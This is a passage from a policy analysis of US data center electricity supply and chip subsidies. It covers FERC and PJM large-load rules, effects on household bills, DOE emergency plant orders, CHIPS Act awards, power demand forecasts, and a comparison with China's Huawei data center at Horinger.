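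PJM therefore had no approved way to make data centers wait for new power plants or to cut them off before other customers. The aim of its plan was sound, because some customers must lose power in a severe shortage, and it is reasonable to start with those who arrived without new supply. The objection about jurisdiction doesn't prevent states from making such rules themselves. Texas, whose main grid is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction, passed a law in 2025 that requires new customers of 75 MW or more to be able to cut their demand in an emergency.

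### What grid operators proposed in November

FERC allowed grid operators to request a pause of up to 90 days while they worked on proposals, according to *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads* by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Patel (2026) reported in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five grid operators had filed new rules by mid-November.

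PJM's plan is the most ambitious. It would study power plants and large loads together and cut the expected study time from two years to one, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026). At an earlier stage, applicants would have to put up money and show that they were ready to build. States would get a clearer account of the upgrades that data centers require, so they could bill the data centers for them. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027.

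John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large power customers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that a combined "mega queue" would instead slow down both power plants and customers. His concern is plausible because when an applicant drops out of a joint study, engineers may have to recalculate the upgrades for the others. PJM hopes that stricter entry requirements will keep out applicants who are likely to drop out. Even if that works, the plan saves a year of study but does not shorten the years it takes to build lines and power plants.

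FERC has approved a separate fast track for power plants. It lets PJM accept up to ten projects a year for two years, each at least 250 MW and able to start within three years, according to Howland's *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects* (2026). Ten projects of the minimum size would add 2.5 GW, while demand is expected to grow by about 5 GW a year.

### Do data centers raise household bills?

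A data center can raise or lower other customers' bills. In a hypothetical region with 9 GW of peak demand, the grid costs $1 billion a year. A 1 GW campus needs new lines that add $50 million a year, and all customers share the total according to their peak demand. If the whole campus opens, the other customers pay 90% of $1.05 billion, or $945 million, so they save $55 million. If the lines are built but the campus never opens, they pay $50 million more. They break even if the campus's peak demand is about 450 MW.

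The Ohio power cooperative Buckeye told FERC that about 10 GW of growth around Dominion's Virginia network, mostly from data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. Regulators worry about projects that shrink or disappear, and FERC wants standard agreements that commit large customers to covering such costs. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's June order failed to settle how to allocate the cost of network upgrades, according to Howland's *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (2026).

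A shortage of power plants also raises bills. PJM's capacity auctions pay nearly all successful plants in an area the same price, so a small shortage can make the whole supply more expensive. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $333 for the year starting in June 2027. PJM's market monitor attributed about $23 billion, nearly half the total cost of three auctions, to existing and expected data centers. Utilities pass much of that on to households.

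The national evidence is more reassuring. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. That fits the example above, because growing demand spreads fixed costs over more sales. But most of those years came before the current shortage in PJM, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a region runs out of spare power plants.

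### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Trump responded to public anger about electricity bills with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed in March 2026. The companies promised to build, bring or buy new generation for their data centers and to pay its full cost, along with the cost of the grid upgrades they need. They also agreed to seek separate electricity rates under which they would pay for this infrastructure whether or not they used the power.

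The pledge is voluntary and sets no penalties. A company becomes legally bound when it signs a contract with a utility or when a regulator approves a rate that applies to it. The Department of Energy (2026) presented FERC's June orders as a way to fulfill the pledge. But even a company that keeps the pledge can push up capacity prices if its data center opens before its power plant does.

PJM's emergency purchase of new capacity shows how hard it is to charge the right customers. PJM planned to fill a shortfall of about 6,800 MW and charge the large loads responsible. Howland's *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (2026) reports that FERC approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) says that PJM filed a revised version a month later and now hopes to start on 1 March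 2027.

By then utilities had lowered their forecasts so much that analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated the purchase might shrink to 630 MW, according to Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). A fall of more than 90% suggests that much of the expected demand was speculative, at least for that year. Utilities may also have become more cautious once a high forecast could leave them paying part of the bill. DOE asked for continuous tracking of whether projects open, shrink or disappear, so that PJM could charge the right customers, according to Howland's *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (2026).

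### Emergency orders to keep old plants open

DOE can also increase supply by preventing power plants from closing. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order a plant to run in an emergency, and since May 2025 Wright has used this authority to keep open plants that their owners planned to retire. The orders last up to 90 days, but he has repeatedly renewed them. On the day of FERC's June orders, DOE announced that it was keeping coal plants open in Indiana.

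The first of these orders covered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which has a capacity of about 1,400 MW. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, reported a net cost of $80 million from late May to the end of September 2025. That is about $430 per MW per day, well above even PJM's price of $333. Customers across much of the Midwest share the cost. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the order in court, arguing that there was no emergency.

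DOE argues that demand is growing faster than companies can replace old plants. In July 2025 it estimated that the risk of blackouts could rise a hundredfold by 2030 if plants closed on schedule and too little reliable capacity replaced them. That estimate assumed large increases in data center demand and counted only new plants that were already far along, so it is more a warning than a forecast. It is also little help in judging whether a particular plant is needed now. The Midwest's grid operator, for example, had already secured enough capacity for the summer of 2025 without Campbell.

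The argument is stronger in PJM, which supported DOE's order to keep two oil and gas units running at Eddystone, near Philadelphia. They can produce about 760 MW, a useful amount in a region that has failed to buy enough capacity. But an order renewed every 90 days gives the owner little reason to pay for major repairs, and old units become less reliable without them.

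## Chip factory subsidies, and whether power or chips are scarcer

A data center with a site, permits and a grid connection still needs chips, which account for most of its cost. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the advanced chips, but factories in Taiwan make them. The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). Congress passed the CHIPS Act in August 2022 to reverse the decline, providing $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research.

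### How the CHIPS Act pays

The Commerce Department awards grants to individual projects and releases the money as each project reaches agreed milestones, such as installing equipment or producing a minimum number of chips. Each milestone has an expected date, which a company can miss without penalty, and a later due date, after which it loses the payment. If a company misses a final "clawback" date for the whole project, Commerce can demand its money back. The department can also use up to $6 billion of the fund for loans and loan guarantees.

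By mid-July 2026, Commerce had awarded about $31.7 billion in direct funding to 24 companies, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. It had paid out $13.1 billion by April, of which $7.9 billion went to Intel. The other companies had received about $5.2 billion, less than a quarter of their awards. They had met every deadline so far, but most of their milestones were still ahead.

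The four largest awards went to these companies:

| Company | Maximum award | Main sites | Change of schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6 billion, including about $5 billion in loans | Arizona | Second factory brought forward from 2028 to 2027 |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio, Oregon | Ohio factory delayed from 2026 to 2030 |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | Idaho, New York | First New York factory delayed from 2028 to 2030 |
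| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Texas | New factory missed its 2024 start |

The investment tax credit can be worth more than the grant. If a company spends $20 billion on a factory, all of it on eligible buildings and equipment, the original 25% credit would give it $5 billion. Congress raised the rate to 35% in July 2025, which makes the credit worth $7 billion. Companies do not have to compete for the credit, and there is no limit on the total amount the government can give out. But construction must begin by the end of 2026, so new projects have only a few weeks left to qualify unless Congress extends the deadline.

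### Equity stakes and renegotiated awards

Trump told Congress in March 2025 to get rid of the CHIPS Act, but his administration has kept the program and bargained for better terms. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a federal award of 4% or less of a project's cost seemed "more appropriate" than the larger shares Biden's officials had agreed to.

TSMC's and Micron's awards fell below 4% of their planned investment because both companies announced larger investments, even though Micron received another $275 million. Samsung's award is still 12.8% of its planned $37 billion. To reach 4% while keeping its full award, Samsung would have to promise about $119 billion. The ratio is a poor measure of value for taxpayers because it falls when a company announces a bigger plan, whether or not it builds the extra factories. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had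 found no publicly cancelled or reduced factory award.

In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of Intel's shares in return for $8.9 billion. Of that, $5.7 billion was still unpaid from Intel's factory award and $3.2 billion came from a program for secure military chips. Commerce also dropped Intel's remaining milestones. GAO reports that Commerce now treats the projects as complete because Intel has spent as much on eligible costs as it was due to receive. Taxpayers may profit from the shares, but the government gave up the right to withhold money if Intel does not finish its factories. That right mattered most in Ohio, where Intel had warned a month before the deal that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers.

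Commerce has since asked for equity in return for several new awards. The largest went to USA Rare Earth, which received $277 million in direct funding and a $1.3 billion loan for mining, metals and magnets. These materials matter for supply chains, but they do little to relieve a shortage of AI chips.

### Where chip policy meets data center policy

The CHIPS Act pays companies to make chips in the United States but does not find them buyers. Federal leases under Biden's order would have helped by requiring tenants to buy US-made chips or plan for their use. The terms printed in the Federal Register required the purchases to be an "appropriate share", by value, of a tenant's leading-edge logic chips. Logic chips do calculations, so the rule did not cover memory chips. Officials had not set the share when Trump revoked the order.

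Trump's order treats chip factories as part of the data center supply chain. Its list of "Covered Components" in the Federal Register includes semiconductors, wafers and packaged circuits. A factory that makes them can therefore become a Qualifying Project, with the same access to permitting help and possible financial support as a power plant. The order does not require data center developers to buy the factory's chips.

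Congress had already exempted some subsidised factories from NEPA review in October 2024. The exemption covered projects that started construction by the end of that year, those that received only loans, and those whose federal aid came to no more than 10% of the cost. These limits are in the statute, unlike the 50% threshold in Trump's order. Micron still needed a review in New York because it planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands.

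### Comparing federal support for chips and power

Data center power has no equivalent of the CHIPS Act. Federal support comes mainly from DOE loans and energy tax credits. In October 2025, DOE guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan for transmission upgrades by the utility AEP. A month later it lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose output Microsoft has agreed to buy. In February 2026 it announced $26.5 billion in loans to two Southern Company utilities for power plants and lines in Georgia and Alabama.

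The last figure is about two-thirds of the CHIPS Act's factory fund, but the utilities have to repay it. If the federal loans lower their interest rate by one percentage point, they save about $265 million a year at first. The loans support electricity for entire regions, so no one can say how much of the benefit goes to data centers.

The July 2025 law that raised the chip credit also cut short the credits for wind and solar. Those projects qualify only if they started construction by 4 July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027. New nuclear plants, geothermal plants and batteries can still qualify into the 2030s. Trump's order provides no new money for its planned support of Qualifying Projects, and only Congress can create a tax credit.

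Congress, worried about depending on Taiwan, designed the CHIPS Act before the AI boom, after a shortage had stopped car production lines. These sums therefore do not show that Washington considers chips scarcer than power. Factories needed subsidies because they cost more to build in the United States. A grant that moves a factory from Taiwan to Arizona makes the supply safer but may not give US data centers any more chips. Power plants, by contrast, can usually recover their costs from customers, and many of their delays come from permits, equipment and grid studies that a grant would not speed up.

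### How much power will data centers need?

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published a widely used federal forecast in December 2024. It estimated how many servers companies would install, partly from chip shipments, and how much electricity the servers and their cooling would use. US data centers of all kinds consumed about 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2023 and would need 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, according to The Power Bill's *AI Power Demand and the US Generation Build-Out* (2026). That is an increase in average power from 20 GW to between 37 and 66 GW.

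Other forecasts cover only AI. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the power industry's research institute, EPRI, with the research group Epoch AI, extrapolates from the growth of AI computing and the efficiency of its hardware. The two groups estimated that US AI capacity was about 5 GW in August 2025 and could grow tenfold, according to Latitude Media's *AI's power needs are growing exponentially*. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton 2026) extends the same trend from 50 GW in 2030 to 500 GW in 2035. Running 500 GW of data centers would take more electricity than all US customers buy today.

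That is a useful warning, but a trend of nearly 60% growth a year can end for many reasons, including a shortage of money. It also doesn't show whether power or chips are scarcer. Forecasters who start from chip shipments, or from past growth in computing, assume the chips will be available and then calculate how much power they need. If factories make fewer chips, power demand will be lower than they forecast.

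DOE's July 2025 warning of a hundredfold rise in blackouts has a similar problem. The department simulated the grid hour by hour under weather from 12 past years. It assumed that data centers would add 50 GW by 2030, near the middle of the forecasts it reviewed, and that 104 GW of plants would close. In that simulation, outages reached more than 800 hours a year. They still rose 34-fold when no plants closed, so under the study's assumptions, Wright's orders to keep old plants open would not be enough.

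Critics objected mainly that DOE counted new plants so narrowly that very little would open in the last years of the decade, even though developers would have time to add more solar farms, batteries and some gas plants. DOE also assumed that every data center would connect on schedule despite the shortage. In practice, utilities would delay many of them long before customers lost power for a month each year. DOE's figures are therefore better evidence of delays for data centers than of coming blackouts.

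### Are chips waiting for power?

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his problem was no longer chip supply but a lack of "warm shells", meaning finished buildings with power where the chips can be installed. CSIS calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. According to Mills (2026), *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, the bank Goldman Sachs also warned in October 2026 that the grid was becoming AI's biggest bottleneck.

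The power shortage is partly a problem of location. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that the United States has enough electricity but cannot get it to the right places. When transmission lines are full, grid operators have to run expensive local plants while cheaper ones elsewhere stand idle. This congestion and similar inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in*. Total supply may also fall short in some places, since the same article reports that the operator of the main Texas grid expects too little power to meet demand in the summer of 2028.

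Chipmakers say the bottleneck is chips. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that he had asked cloud companies about electricity, and that they said they had planned their power supply years earlier and he should worry about TSMC's output instead. Customers have a reason to tell a supplier to build more factories, just as Microsoft has a reason to tell officials that power is scarce. The two accounts can both be true, because some companies secured sites early while others bought chips first.

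Besides a processor, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly) and advanced packaging to join the memory and processor closely together. Few companies can supply either at scale. SK hynix, the leading supplier of this memory, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. In January 2026, the head of the chip software company Synopsys expected the wider memory shortage to last through 2027. TSMC began producing Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona in 2025 but still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

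US subsidies will be slow to increase the supply of chips. Micron's New York factory will not open until 2030, and Amkor has moved the start of its packaging plant in Arizona from 2027 to 2028. GAO also found that the Commerce Department has cancelled or paused awards under its advanced packaging research program and has no detailed plan for replacing them.

Global chip sales were 79% higher by value in March 2026 than a year earlier. If power were the only limit in 2026, unused chips would pile up and companies would order fewer. Part of the increase reflects higher memory prices, and some buyers may be stockpiling, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that chips had become plentiful.

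### Can companies pay their way out of a power shortage?

Electricity supply is a small part of the cost of an AI data center. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* puts the cost of a 1 GW site at about $30 billion, including $20 billion for chips, and the cost of a gas plant big enough to run it at about $3.5 billion, a figure it takes from Epoch AI. These are rough estimates, scaled up from the cost of smaller sites. Doubling the price of the gas plant would raise the combined cost from $33.5 billion to $37 billion, or by about 10%.

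If the chips lose their value evenly over five years, leaving them idle for a year while waiting also wastes $4 billion, more than the original price of the gas plant. A company in that position should be willing to pay for costly turbines, fuel cells, or solar panels with large batteries. The energy secretary's advisory board found that companies could also send some AI requests to regions where the grid is less strained, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*, though they would still need reliable power plants.

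The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* also concludes that the United States can technically meet the demand with gas, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. Meeting it would require 10% to 20% more gas production, and new export terminals add about the same amount of demand.

This is a good argument that a rich developer can get power for one site, but a weaker one that the whole industry can. Turbine makers cannot quickly double their output, so at first paying more mostly changes who gets the next turbine, and a utility that serves households may be outbid. A state can also refuse to approve a transmission line, however much developers are willing to pay. Still, power comes from many technologies and suppliers, whereas a company that cannot get memory or packaging has very few alternatives. Over several years, that probably makes the power shortage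 easier to overcome than the chip shortage.

### China has the power but not the chips

In China, energy is abundant and chips are scarce. The government appears to want data centers to absorb surplus renewable power, according to Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026). One place it is trying this is Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, has one of the country's largest AI data centers.

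In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the data center's computing capacity for Epoch AI. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers could draw. They used Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were inside. The three buildings in operation had the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, an older model that researchers use as a common unit.

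That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. The method is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is about 12% of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100s in early 2028, when a fifth building opens.

Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). US export controls limit Huawei's access to advanced manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory, and its best current chip has less than a third of the performance of Nvidia's B300.

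This weakens the Action Plan's argument that AI dominance depends on matching China's growth in energy capacity, since China has built far more power plants and still has much less AI computing. It does not prove that chips are the main limit in the United States, where companies can buy the Nvidia chips that China struggles to get. China's energy could become a bigger advantage if it solves its shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, though by then Nvidia should also get about nine times as much computing from each gigabyte.
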